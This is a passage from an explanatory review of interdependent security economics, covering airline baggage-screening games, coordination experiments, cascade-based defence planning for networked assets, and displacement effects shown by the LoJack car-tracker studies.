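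Kearns and Ortiz said they hoped a 1 per cent risk was unrealistically high, but argued that the relationship between the numbers mattered, not their size. This is only partly right. If we divide every risk and the cost of screening by 100, screening still costs 90 per cent of the expected loss from a carrier's own bags, but no carrier has more than a 1 per cent chance of receiving a bomb from the others. All 122 would then screen without any encouragement. The simulation shows that a few busy carriers could bring in the rest if transferred risks were very large, but it isn't evidence that real carriers were in that position in 2002.

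Kearns and Ortiz described the three busiest carriers as one of perhaps many groups that could have this effect. They did not report testing whether two carriers, or three smaller ones, would have been enough.

### What a computer can work out quickly

Finding one equilibrium is easy, even with many parties that all differ. Heal and Kunreuther described a method, which they credited to Kearns, that starts with everyone investing and lets anyone who would rather not invest drop out. Each departure makes investment less attractive to the rest, so others may drop out too, but nobody who has left will want to return. The process must therefore stop eventually, and the parties' choices at that point form an equilibrium.

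Finding *all* the equilibria is harder. Kearns and Ortiz gave a fast method for the case where each party spreads its risk evenly. A group of 122 such parties has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible combinations of choices, but its equilibria fall into at most 7,626 sets. The method ranks the parties by the ratio of the cost of protection to the expected loss from their own direct risk. Parties with lower ratios are more willing to invest.

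The even-spread method no longer works when each party passes risk only to particular others, as in most real networks. Kearns and Ortiz proved that if only some parties' choices are known, deciding whether any equilibrium is consistent with them is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The problem is NP-complete even if each party directly affects no more than three others and all pass on the same amount of risk.

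Testing a proposed coalition is still quick, because its members invest even when it isn't in their interest. The analyst starts with only the coalition investing, lets others join whenever investing benefits them, and checks whether anyone has still not invested. If everyone joins, no other outcome is stable. With 122 carriers, there are 295,240 possible groups of three, and a computer could check them all. There are more than 100 trillion groups of ten, so trial and error becomes impractical if the smallest coalition that works is large.

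### Do people follow in experiments?

Airlines in the model respond to any difference in average costs, however small, but people may not. In *Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings*, Gong, Heal and colleagues (2011) tested whether a few members could change a group's behaviour. They put 288 people into 48 groups of six. In every round, each player chose whether to pay 32 "talers" for protection against losing 100 (50 talers were worth a dollar). Each unprotected player had a 40 per cent chance of suffering a loss directly and exposed every other player in the group to a 20 per cent risk of one.

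These figures give a player the following average costs, in talers:

| Other players who protect themselves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with protection | 99 | 91 | 81 | 68 | 52 | 32 |
| Cost without protection | 80 | 75 | 69 | 61 | 52 | 40 |

In some groups, two of the six players could buy protection for only 10 talers, which made buying it their best choice whatever the others did. Other groups had no discount. In a second version of the game, players paid the average loss for certain instead of risking a loss of 100. Each group played 20 rounds, followed by 20 more in which nobody had a discount.

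The discount for two players usually improved coordination and raised the group's total earnings, whether losses were certain or not. The effect was stronger than the theory predicts, because the two players were not a critical coalition. With only two others protected, a player expects to pay 81 with protection and 69 without it. Gong, Heal and colleagues put the tipping point at four other protected players, where the two choices cost the same on average.

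A likely reason is that the discount changed what players expected of each other. If a player thinks the five others are equally likely to buy protection, each independently of the rest, buying it is worthwhile only if that likelihood is above 78 per cent. If the player is sure of two of them, the threshold for each of the other three falls to 64 per cent. With two members certain to buy, an optimistic group could therefore reach full protection, though a pessimistic one would still fail. *Reducing strategic uncertainty increases group protection in collective risk social dilemmas*, by Steimanis, Struwe and colleagues (2025), provides similar evidence from experiments in which groups protected themselves more when players no longer had to guess whether others would cooperate.

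After the discount ended, most groups with uncertain losses kept coordinating well, while coordination declined in groups with certain losses. The model allows for lasting success, since protection costs 32 and is worth 40 to a player whose neighbours all have it. But it can't explain why success lasted in only one version of the game, because average costs were the same in both. Gong, Heal and colleagues suggest that when losses are certain, a discount can displace players' other reasons for cooperating, leaving them without those reasons when it ends.

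Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, found much less evidence that people follow. He divided 95 students into 15 groups, and each group played 15 rounds under one of three sets of rules. In the basic game, players in groups of seven chose whether to pay 4 cents for protection against losing 24 cents. In the second version, protection was half price. In the third, groups had five players, with the odds set as if two more members always had protection.

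| Game | Others who must protect before it pays to join them | Share of choices to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | about 37% |
| Half price for all | 3 | 63% |
| Two members always protected | 5, including those two | 43% (excluding those two) |

Halving the price clearly increased protection, but the two protected members had only a small effect on the others, which could have been chance. The experiment is a weak test of critical coalitions, because five members would have had to protect before the rest had a financial reason to follow, and Shafran supplied only two. Players also had little to gain by following, since a player who joined six protected others at full price gained only about 0.8 cents a round on average.

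Several differences could explain why two protected members seemed to help in one experiment but not in the other. In the experiment by Gong, Heal and colleagues, the early protectors were real players, and a fully protected group faced no risk. In Shafran's, the two existed only in the odds that the players saw, and every player in a fully protected group still had an 8 per cent chance of a loss. The experiments also differed in length and stakes, so we can't tell which differences mattered.

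### Luck gets in the way

Shafran's groups reached one of the two equilibria, with everyone protected or nobody, in only about 3 per cent of rounds, and showed no sign of settling into a stable pattern. Players seem to have responded more to their own luck than to what the others did. Those who lost money while unprotected were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy protection in the next round, but players were no more likely to buy it after a round in which buying would have been the better choice.

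Ten of the groups then played a simpler game with the same average payoffs, in which both options were free and differed only in the chance of a loss. They reached an equilibrium in 10 per cent of rounds, which fell back to 4 per cent when they returned to the original game. Weighing a certain cost against an uncertain benefit therefore seems to make coordination harder, although the groups rarely coordinated in either game.

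*Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) reports a larger experiment, with 520 people, mostly students, that measured how uncertainty affects cooperation between two players. Each pair played ten rounds before the players changed partners. Protection cost 12 talers, and any loss hit both players. Based on average costs, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. No leader can tip such a game, because a player has no financial reason to follow. The experiment therefore tests willingness to cooperate.

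| Loss that starts with an unprotected player | Players who learned their partner's choice | Players who learned only the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 57% invested | not tested |
| 60% chance of losing 19 | 38% | 46% |
| 40% chance of losing 25 | 27% | 34% |
| 20% chance of losing 50 | 25% | 26% |

Players invested far more often when losses were certain. This is partly because, when losses were uncertain, unprotected players who escaped a loss learned that they could do better by not investing. When a player had not invested but their partner had, suffering a loss raised the player's odds of investing in the next round by about two-thirds.

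Investment also fell as losses became rarer and larger. Real breaches are rarer than the losses in any of these games, so the pattern may be bad for security. But the pay-offs differed slightly between the games. If a partner invested, going without protection saved an average of only 0.6 talers when the chance of a loss was 60 per cent, compared with 2 talers in the other games. That smaller saving could explain some of the extra investment in the 60 per cent games. The difference between the 20 and 40 per cent games was not statistically significant.

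Telling players what their partner had done made little difference to total investment, but it did affect how they responded to each other. Under full feedback, a player's odds of investing were 2.4 times as high if the partner had just invested. Players who had to infer the partner's choice from their losses hardly responded to it. This suggests that members of a real network need to see a leader's investment itself. An absence of breaches may not persuade them, since it could just as easily be luck.

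More recent evidence suggests that uncertainty doesn't always weaken cooperation. In *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* (2025), Vesely and Wengström had people play a game in which each could contribute to a shared good. Cooperation in such games usually declines over time, but adding risk prevented this, whether the players' risks were independent or linked. Informal insurance between players doesn't seem to explain the effect. This game isn't about protection, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the effect of uncertainty depends on which part of the game is uncertain.

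### Moving first, and talking

Letting people act in turn seems to help them coordinate. In *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) ran a security game with one good equilibrium and one bad one. Players often failed to coordinate when they chose simultaneously, and did better when they could decide who would move first.

The six-player game above shows why. If five players have visibly bought protection, the last one pays 32 to join them and expects to lose 40 otherwise. The fifth player can foresee this and also does best by joining, and the same reasoning works back to the first. The first player can therefore buy protection safely, provided that everyone is rational and knows that the others are. When all six choose at once, no player can be sure that the others will buy protection.

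Hess and colleagues also saw more coordinated investment when a player's own investment would prevent the largest single threat that player faced. This fits the model, in which a party's decision depends less on others when little of its risk comes from them.

Communication may help too, though the evidence comes from a different kind of game. *Al Qaida at the Bar* reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers played members of a terrorist group trying to coordinate. Groups succeeded 11 per cent of the time without communication, 19 per cent when a leader could send messages to members, and 27 per cent when all members could post messages anonymously, so most attempts failed even under the best conditions. If the result carries over to defenders, a forum where companies can tell each other what they plan to do might achieve more than announcements from the largest company.

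In most of these experiments, individuals made the decisions, whereas in a company several people usually decide together. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther found that groups cooperated less than individuals in a prisoner's dilemma when losses were certain, but more when losses were uncertain. Their later paper, *Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?* (2013), traced part of the difference to guilt and blame. People deciding for a group worried more about risk because they didn't want to be responsible if something went wrong. Experiments with individuals may therefore understate how willing companies are to protect each other.

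## How much is a target worth once indirect losses are counted?

A company that owns a whole network has to decide which assets to protect first. Ranking them only by what each is worth on its own can give the wrong order. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2012) divides the harm from an attack into intrinsic worth and indirect loss. Intrinsic worth is the loss if an attacker compromises one asset and the damage stops there. Indirect loss is the expected loss at other assets as a result of that compromise.

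To find the expected loss from an attack on a target *t*, multiply each asset's worth by the chance that the attack affects it, and add up the results:

expected loss from attacking *t* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *z*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the worth of asset *i* and *z*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that an attack on *t* affects *i*. The sum includes *t* itself.

Suppose a company has a login server worth 1, because it is cheap to replace, and five databases worth 4 each that depend on it. If an attacker takes over the server, the compromise spreads to each database with probability 0.5. The expected loss from an attack on the server is then 1 + 5 × 0.5 × 4 = 11. The loss from an attack on one database is 4, because nothing else depends on it. A company that ranked its assets by intrinsic worth would protect the server last, although an attack on it does almost three times as much damage on average.

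The company doesn't need to know the 0.5 precisely, because the server is the most damaging target as long as the chance of spread to each database is above 15 per cent.

### How a cascade spreads

To work out the chances, Letchford and Vorobeychik used the independent cascade model, which researchers had mostly applied to diseases and to the adoption of new products. Each edge has its own probability of passing on a compromise. The cascade then runs as follows:

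1. The attacker compromises one node.
2. That node has one chance to pass the compromise along each of its edges.
3. Each newly compromised node has one chance to do the same.
4. The cascade ends when a round adds no new nodes.

Unlike in the SIS model, nodes never recover during a cascade. The same process can also be run by tossing a weighted coin for every edge at the start, deleting the edges that fail, and counting every node the attacked node can still reach.

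If there is only one route between two nodes, the chance of spread is the product of the probabilities along it. If there are several, their probabilities can't simply be added. Suppose the company also has a reporting tool worth 10 that draws on all five databases, again with a 0.5 chance of spread along each edge. A compromise of the server reaches the tool through any one database with probability 0.25. Adding the five routes would give 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. The tool stays safe only if all five routes fail, so the chance of compromise is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. An attack on the server now causes an expected loss of about 18.6, compared with 10 for an attack on the tool itself.

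In a real network many routes share edges, so even this shortcut fails. Letchford and Vorobeychik instead simulated 10,000 cascades and averaged the losses, though their defence plans stopped improving after about 1,000. For the server and its five databases, the average loss over 1,000 simulated attacks would typically be within about 0.14 of the true figure of 11.

The model assumes that each edge's coin toss is independent, which is doubtful if one stolen password opens all five databases. Either all of them would then fail or none would. The expected loss from an attack on the server would still be 11, but the company would lose 21 half the time and 1 the other half, instead of usually losing something in between. This difference matters to a company that could survive a loss of 13 but not of 21. A shared password also changes expected losses further along the network, because it lowers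 the chance that the attack reaches the reporting tool from 0.76 to 0.48.

### When only the attacked node's defence matters

Much of Letchford and Vorobeychik's analysis relies on the assumption that the chance of an attack spreading from one asset to another depends only on the defence at the asset the attacker hits first. Protecting a database therefore stops attacks aimed directly at it, but not a compromise that arrives from the server. Kunreuther and Heal made the same assumption about bags transferred between airlines.

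The problem is much easier to compute if an asset's defence matters only when the attacker strikes that asset. A computer can then calculate the loss from each possible attack once and treat the assets separately, rather than compare every combination of protected and unprotected assets. With 100 assets, there are about 10³⁰ such combinations.

Vorobeychik, in *Security and Network Effects* (2011), argued that the assumption fits most computer networks, because companies choose their defences against outside threats separately from their defences against inside ones. He gave no data on how many companies do this. NotPetya's spread through flat networks fits his description, but a company that divides its network into sealed sections doesn't.

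The assumption that protection can't stop internal spread clearly fails for vaccines, which protect people no matter who exposes them. *Strategic Analysis of Complex Security Scenarios* (Vorobeychik, 2012), a longer report on the same work, showed how much a planner can lose by relying on the assumption when it is false. Suppose a hub worth 100 is linked to 100 worthless nodes, a compromise always spreads, and protection costs 1 per node. A planner who makes the assumption would think that saving the hub requires protecting all 101 nodes. That costs more than the hub is worth, so the planner protects nothing and loses 100. If protection does stop internal spread, the planner could have saved the hub for 1 by protecting it alone.

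In *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems*, Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023) studied when internal barriers are better than a strong perimeter. In their model, an attacker has to break through a series of nodes to reach a target, and spending on any node lowers the chance that the attacker gets past it. If money is equally effective everywhere, the perimeter is the best place to spend it, because stopping an attacker there also protects everything further in. An internal barrier can be better if the same money buys more protection there.

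For example, suppose an office computer worth 10 leads through an internal firewall to a factory controller worth 1,000. Each unit spent on the computer cuts the attacker's chance of getting past it by 63 per cent. If spending on the firewall is equally effective, the best use of two units is to spend both on the computer, which leaves an expected loss of 137. If each unit spent on the firewall instead cuts the chance of getting past it by 86 per cent, spending both units there reduces the expected loss to 28.

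In Oruganti and colleagues' example, an industrial control system, the best plan put about two-fifths of the budget into an internal node and left an expected loss of 587. Spending only at the two entry points left an expected loss of about 20,900. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the entry-point plan spent 4.5 units and the best plan spent 5. Oruganti and colleagues also chose the worths by judgement, so the example shows that internal barriers can matter a great deal but doesn't show how much they matter in a typical factory.

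In *Securing interdependent assets*, Vorobeychik and Letchford (2015) described their 2012 model as "a highly restricted special case". In the newer model, protection can slow the spread within the network, and the attacker can hit several targets at once. Finding the exact best protection plan takes too long for all but small networks, so they used a search that improves the plan one node at a time. On networks of 10 to 20 nodes, where they could also find the exact answer, the search's results were statistically indistinguishable from it.

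### Planning against an attacker who is watching

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender goes first, choosing the probability of protecting each asset on a given day. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which assets are protected that day, and strikes where the expected gain is highest.

We now return to the server and five databases, without the reporting tool. We assume that protection stops every direct attack, that its price covers protecting one node all the time, and that the attacker gains whatever the company loses.

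| Price per node | Best plan | Total cost | Plan that ignores the links | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Protect all six nodes all the time | 3 | Protect each database 75% of the time and the server never | 12.9 |
| 2 | Protect the server 64% of the time and the databases never | 5.3 | Protect nothing | 11 |

At a price of 2, protecting the server 64 per cent of the time reduces the expected loss from an attack on it from 11 to 4, the same as for an attack on a database. Protecting it more often would be a waste, because the attacker would choose a database instead. At a price of 0.5, the company that ignores the links is worse off than if it had bought no protection, because it pays to guard the databases and the attacker attacks the server.

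The company could protect the server part of the time, for instance by checking logins by hand on randomly chosen days. This saves money only if the attacker can't tell which days those are. If the attacker can find out, the company does better to protect the server all the time, for a total cost of 6.

For larger networks, Letchford and Vorobeychik used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution when costs and limits are proportional to the choices. For each target, a computer finds the defender's best plan among those that would make the attacker choose that target. It then picks the best of these plans. If the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, a single calculation is enough.

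The losses are estimated by simulation, so they contain errors. Vorobeychik proved that, when one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender who plans with these estimates loses at most twice the largest estimation error more than under the best plan. This guarantee doesn't extend to attackers with other aims, because a small error can then change which target they seem to prefer.

An attacker's aims can completely change the best inspection plan. Vorobeychik gave the example of a carmaker that values only its two finished models, while an attacker values all seven items in the supply chain equally. At one inspection cost, the best plan was to inspect only two early components. These mattered least to the carmaker but were the attacker's most attractive targets, because damage to them could spread to the most other items.

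The method also covers accidents, whose location doesn't depend on the defences. If one of the six nodes fails at random, the server fails only a sixth of the time, so protecting it saves an average of 1.83 and isn't worth a price of 2. Letchford and Vorobeychik found that plans designed for attackers did much worse than the best plan when failures were random, especially when protection was moderately priced. They also found that offering cheaper, weaker protection, such as one that stops half of attacks for an eighth of the price, lowered total costs considerably.

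### Results on random and real networks

Letchford and Vorobeychik tested their method on random networks of 100 nodes, usually averaging results over 100 networks. They gave each node a random worth between 0 and 1 and each edge a 0.5 chance of passing on a compromise. In some networks, every pair of nodes had the same probability of being linked. In others, new nodes linked mainly to nodes that already had many links, which produces hubs.

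Letchford and Vorobeychik's plans cost the defender much less than plans that ignored the links, and less than protecting the best-connected nodes first, a rule borrowed from vaccination. The paper shows these gaps in graphs but doesn't give figures for them. One graph is ambiguous because it is labelled as having an average of one link per node, but the link probability in the caption, 0.1, would give about ten.

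Their plans were bound to win, because they scored every plan with the same model that had produced theirs. The comparisons show how much a defender could gain if the model were right. The vaccination rule was also at a disadvantage, since protecting a hub helps much less if a compromise can still pass through it. Vorobeychik addressed this in his longer report by letting protection block spread completely, but the rule still did significantly worse in small networks.

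*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) tested a different shortcut and found a similar result, using a map of 33 nodes and 57 edges with four largely separate ways in. In one comparison, attackers succeeded 9 per cent of the time against the best plan and 27.5 per cent against a plan based on the shortest route. The best plan concentrated on nodes that lay on several routes.

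Letchford and Vorobeychik tested the speed of their method on a map of 6,474 of the separately run networks that make up the internet, with 13,233 links between them. The calculation took less than an hour, and their plan again did much better than protecting the best-connected nodes. The links were real, but the 0.5 chance of spread along each was an assumption, so the result is weak evidence of how vulnerable the internet is.

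Another network consisted of 18 American infrastructure sectors, such as energy and transport. The researchers inferred 94 dependencies between sectors from government websites. They gave each dependency a 0.5 or 0.1 chance of spread and each sector a worth of 0.2, 0.5 or 1. At a protection cost of about 0.2 per sector, the best plan left some sectors unprotected, including national monuments and the defence industry.

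Vorobeychik then assigned worth only to monuments, as if a powerful lobby had captured the budget. Nearly every sector now received full protection, because monuments depend directly or indirectly on almost all of them. But protecting 15 sectors would cost about 3, and the highest worth on the usual scale was 1. The spending makes sense only if monuments are worth more than it costs, so the lobby must have greatly inflated their worth as well as setting everything else to zero.

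The last network had 66 banks at the centre of Fedwire. Each bank was worth 0.5, and the chance of spread rose with the size of payment flows, from 0.05 to 0.5. This is much rougher than Eisenbach and colleagues' replay of real payments.

In the banking network and the random networks with hubs, total spending on protection peaked twice as the price of protection rose. The example of the server and databases shows why. At low prices, the company protects all six nodes, and its spending rises with the price to about 4.5. At a price of about 0.75, it stops protecting the databases, and spending drops below 0.5. It keeps buying part-time protection for the server until the price reaches 11, by which point it is spending 7.

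### Does the shape of the network matter?

Earlier research had found that networks with hubs are especially vulnerable to targeted attacks, but Letchford and Vorobeychik found almost no difference between networks with and without hubs until protection became expensive. They attribute this to the earlier studies having no defender, since a sensible defender guards the hubs most heavily. When protection is very cheap, the structure of the network also matters little because the defender protects every node, which costs the same in any network with the same number of nodes.

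When protection was expensive, networks with hubs did worse, and the more a network resembled a star, the harder it was to defend. In a star of 100 nodes worth 1 each, with a 0.5 chance of spread either way along each edge, an attack on the hub causes an expected loss of 50.5 and an attack on an outer node causes one of 26. Even if the hub is protected, an attacker can still cause an expected loss of 26 by attacking any of the 99 outer nodes. A network is easy to defend when a few targets matter far more than the rest, because the defender can concentrate on them.

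In the inoculation game, by contrast, protecting the hub of a star network minimized the total cost, because the infection couldn't pass through a protected hub. Vorobeychik's longer report connects the two results. In networks with large hubs, the defender's total cost was high when protection did nothing to stop internal spread and low when it stopped that spread completely. In networks without hubs, whether protection stopped internal spread made little difference. Internal barriers are therefore most valuable in networks where a few nodes connect all the others.

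The number of links mattered more than their arrangement. Letchford and Vorobeychik reported that losses rose sharply once the average node had more than one link. If an attack has a 0.5 chance of spreading across each link, an attack on a randomly chosen node in a large random network affects two nodes on average when the average node has one link, and four when it has 1.5. Above an average of two links, a single attack can reach a sizeable share of the network.

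They also reported that spending on protection eventually fell in dense networks because protecting everything was too expensive. That can't be right with their numbers. Protecting all 100 nodes would cost 4, while an attack on an unprotected network with eight links per node would cost more than 40, so the best plan would protect every node and reduce the loss to zero. Their description would make sense if they had accidentally swapped the curves for loss and spending. The total of the two should still rise steeply with the number of links.

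Vorobeychik found another threshold when the attacker could hit several targets at once. Spending on protection stayed low while the attacker could strike only a few targets, then jumped once the number passed a certain point. That point was higher when protection was more expensive.

### Errors in the map

Few companies know all the links in their own networks. Letchford and Vorobeychik assumed that the defender's map had a small chance of being wrong about any pair of nodes. In a network with hubs and an average of two links per node, an error rate of 1 per cent greatly increased the defender's costs when the chance of spread was 0.5, but errors had relatively little effect when it was 0.1.

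An error rate of 1 per cent can leave many links off a network map. Suppose a map of 100 nodes shows links between about 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs. If each pair has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the map will include about one false link and miss nearly 50 real ones. The true network then has about 50 per cent more links than the map shows. When compromises spread easily, the additional links can be enough to turn small cascades into large ones.

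Part of the extra cost would also arise with a perfect map, because more links make a network more dangerous even to a defender who knows about all of them. The experiment therefore overstates what a company would gain from mapping its network more accurately. But it suggests that missing links are a bigger problem than false ones, because there are many more places where a link could be missing.

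### Where the numbers could come from

Companies usually estimate an asset's worth by asking the people who run it. Those people need to estimate only what the company would lose if the asset failed and everything else kept working. For a login server, this might be the cost of a replacement and a few hours of staff time. If they also include the resulting losses at the databases, the cascade model will add those losses a second time. In the example, a server worth 11 would appear to be worth 21.

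The values of some assets can't simply be added together. Suppose two servers hold copies of the same records. Losing only one does almost no harm, but losing both is a disaster, so the loss can't be calculated by adding up a fixed value for each server. *Nonadditive security games* (2017) warns that ignoring such combined effects could be catastrophic, and criticises earlier work, including Vorobeychik and Letchford's, for covering only specific kinds of dependency.

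Spread probabilities are harder to estimate. In *Building Resilience in Cybersecurity*, Awiszus, Bell and colleagues (2023) noted that data on past incidents are scarce and may mislead because the threat keeps changing. They simulated infections on artificial networks, partly to find which nodes contribute most to the overall risk. Simulation can compare defences under many assumptions, but it can't show which assumptions are true.

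For some systems, engineers can work out how the parts depend on each other from their physical connections. *Optimizing defensive investments in energy-based cyber-physical systems* (Wood and Bagchi, 2015) does this for power grids, translating the physical connections between companies into a measure of how much each depends on the others. For a computer network, engineers could start with a list of which accounts can log in to which machines. Testers could then try to move between a sample of those machines.

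Oruganti and colleagues based the chances of compromise in their industrial example on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws. Scores already exist for many flaws, but they weren't designed as probabilities. For a second example, a remote attack on a car, they used a scale from "very low" (0.25) to "high" (1) and interpreted only the order in which the plan ranked the car's components.

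The manufacturer had prioritised two of the top three components in that ranking. This is weaker support than it seems, because Oruganti and colleagues set several of the car's numbers after reading the report that described the manufacturer's response.

Ranking targets is still a sensible goal, because the order often stays the same even when the estimates are far off. In the first example, the server ranks first whether the chance of spread is 20 or 90 per cent. A company can vary each uncertain number across its plausible range and refine only the estimates that change the ranking.

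### Counting the same loss twice

If several organisations own the assets, their losses from the same attack will differ. Suppose a hosting company owns the server and five customers own one database each. If the server is attacked, the host loses 1 and each customer loses an expected 2, so the total loss is 11. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) values targets this way, with each defender considering the chance that a failure will spread to its own assets. The total is right because each asset's worth counts towards only one owner's loss.

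Compensation can break this rule. Suppose the host has agreed to pay 3 to each customer whose database is compromised, so it now expects to lose 8.5 from an attack on the server. If the customers report the full damage of 10 without subtracting what the host pays them, the total appears to be 18.5. The actual total is still 11, because compensation only moves part of the loss from one organisation to another.

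Sales between companies cause a similar problem. If an attack stops a carmaker from building a £30,000 car that needs £20,000 of parts, adding the carmaker's lost sales to its suppliers' gives £50,000, which counts the parts twice. An estimate should instead add the companies' lost profits to the costs they still have to pay, such as rent.

Adding up the losses from different attacks is also a mistake. In the server example, the losses from separate attacks on the six assets add up to 11 + 5 × 4 = 31, but everything the company owns is worth only 21. Each figure is correct for an attack on that asset, but the figures overlap because a database lost along with the server can't be lost again in a direct attack.

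Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes*, avoided the overlap by dividing each asset's worth among the nodes that support it. In their example of a mobile phone network, a controller might receive 30 per cent of the worth of each base station that relies on it. If the server receives half the worth of each database, it counts for 11 and each database for 2, for a total of 21. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) builds on the same kind of model.

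Dividing worth in this way suits a defender who wants to share out a fixed budget or follow an attack through several stages. But it understates the harm from a single attack on a database, which causes a total loss of 4. The database's owner should use that full loss when deciding whether to protect it.

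## What changes when the attacker chooses the weakest way in?

A burglar can compare two flats and pick the easier one, so if Ben secures his flat, his neighbour Anna may become more likely to be burgled. This shift of attacks from protected targets to less protected ones is called displacement. By contrast, a sprinkler in Ben's flat does not make a fire more likely to start in Anna's.

Suppose a burglar will rob either Anna's flat or Ben's this year and take goods worth 1,000. An alarm costs 300, and its only effect is to send him to the other flat if that one has no alarm. Without alarms, he chooses at random, so each owner expects to lose 500. If only Anna buys one, she pays 300 and Ben loses 1,000. If both buy one, the burglar chooses at random again, so each owner pays 300 and still expects to lose 500. Buying an alarm saves each owner 200 whatever the other does, so both buy one and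 end up worse off than if neither had. Real alarms also deter some burglars altogether, but part of an owner's reason for buying one is still that it shifts risk to the neighbour.

### Hidden trackers and advertised ones

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden inside a car. If someone steals the car, the police can switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so a thief has to assume that any car might.

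Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated how much one owner's LoJack protects other people's cars. LoJack needs local police cooperation, so it arrived in different cities at different times, starting in Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by 1994. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the data ran from 1981 to 1994, covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population.

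Car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and more modestly in the rest of the state. In central cities, every three LoJacks prevented about one theft a year, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), NBER's summary of a study it first circulated.

This is a large effect for a device that only about 2 per cent of cars had five years after its arrival. One likely reason is that "chop shops", which strip stolen cars for parts, handle many cars. If 3 per cent of cars have LoJack, a shop that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78 per cent chance of receiving at least one with a transmitter, which can lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles, LoJack helped break up 53 of these shops.

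A car owner who installs LoJack gets little of the benefit. NBER puts the average loss from a theft at about $4,000 without LoJack and $1,000 with it. If thieves steal 3 per cent of cars each year, the device saves its owner an average of $90 a year. It also prevents a third of a theft a year, which saves other people about $1,333. The owner's share is about 6 per cent, consistent with Ayres and Levitt's estimate of less than 10 per cent. They also estimated that an additional LoJack in a high-crime area had been worth up to 15 times as much to society as it cost, which means far too few people were buying it.

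The cities that got LoJack had more car theft than average, about 18 thefts a year per 1,000 people compared with 12 across all the cities, so theft might have fallen there anyway. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which makes a general fall in crime an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a trend specific to car theft.

In Mexico, the same device worked more like a visible alarm, because Ford installed LoJack in all new cars of certain models in certain states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48 per cent, but that thefts of the same models rose in states without LoJack, offsetting 18 per cent of the reduction.

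An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states. It found no significant change in thefts of unequipped cars within the LoJack states, or of cars in distant states. The published figure for displacement is much lower than the draft's, which suggests that some thefts moved, but far from all.

### Does displacement encourage protection?

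Heal and Kunreuther argued that airlines are more likely to invest in screening when attackers shift to those that don't screen. They assumed that an airline without screening faces more attacks as more of the others screen, which makes screening more valuable to it. But the other airlines that don't screen also attract more attacks, so each of them passes on more bombs. Heal and Kunreuther therefore also had to assume that the total harm an airline without screening receives from others falls as more of them screen. They thought this was generally reasonable but gave no evidence for it.

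Even when that assumption holds, their formula leaves out a side effect of screening. If airline A starts to screen, attackers turn to the airlines that still don't, and some of the extra bombs reach A in transferred bags.

Take three identical airlines, each of which would lose 1,000 in an explosion. When none of them screens, each has a 0.1 chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 0.1 chance of sending one to each of the others. Suppose that attackers make the same total number of attempts as long as any airline is unprotected. Screening is then worth the following amounts to A:

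| Other airlines that screen | No displacement | Displacement, by Heal and Kunreuther's formula | Displacement, including attacks that A diverts to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 81 | −6.5 |
| 1 | 90 | 127.5 | −22.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 | 300 |

If neither of the others screens, screening leaves A slightly worse off even if it is free. If both of the others screen, screening is worth three times as much to A as it would be without displacement. At a cost of 50, screening would be a dominant strategy without displacement, but with displacement "nobody screens" is also an equilibrium.

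The effect the formula leaves out is smaller in larger groups, because a diverted bomb is less likely to come back to A. With ten airlines, if none of the others screen and each has a total transfer risk of 0.2, screening is worth about 63 to A, while the formula gives 82.

Heal and Kunreuther also expected critical coalitions to bring in the remaining airlines more easily, because their members make those airlines more attractive targets. In the three-airline example, this is true of a coalition of two but not of one.

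### A game with one attack

*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) makes the attacker a player instead of assuming how attacks would shift. Each site chooses whether to pay for protection, and the attacker, without seeing those choices, attacks one site or none. The attacker gains whatever the sites lose, minus the cost of attacking. An attack can harm the site where it begins or spread to a neighbour, but no further.

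In this game, *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds at an unprotected site if the attacker chooses that site. The site's direct risk is therefore *p* times the chance that it is chosen. The parameter α is the chance that a transferred attack gets past a site's protection. Protection stops no transferred attacks when α = 1, as with baggage screening, and stops all of them when α = 0, as with a perfect vaccine.

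Chan and colleagues assumed that protection is worth buying for a site that knows it will be attacked, and that an unprotected site is worth attacking. Under these assumptions, any equilibrium must involve chance, because if all choices are fixed, someone always gains by changing theirs. If the attacker is certain to attack a particular site, that site will protect itself, and the attacker will do better to attack another site or none. If the attacker is certain not to attack, no site will buy protection, and attacking becomes worthwhile.

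When α = 1, protection saves a site *pL* multiplied by its chance of being attacked. The site is indifferent between protecting itself and not when:

chance of being attacked = *c*/(*pL*)

This formula doesn't include the neighbours' choices. In the airline model, a careless neighbour made A's screening less valuable because A could receive one bomb through its own desks and another from B. A single attack can't come both ways, so A's protection is never wasted for that reason.

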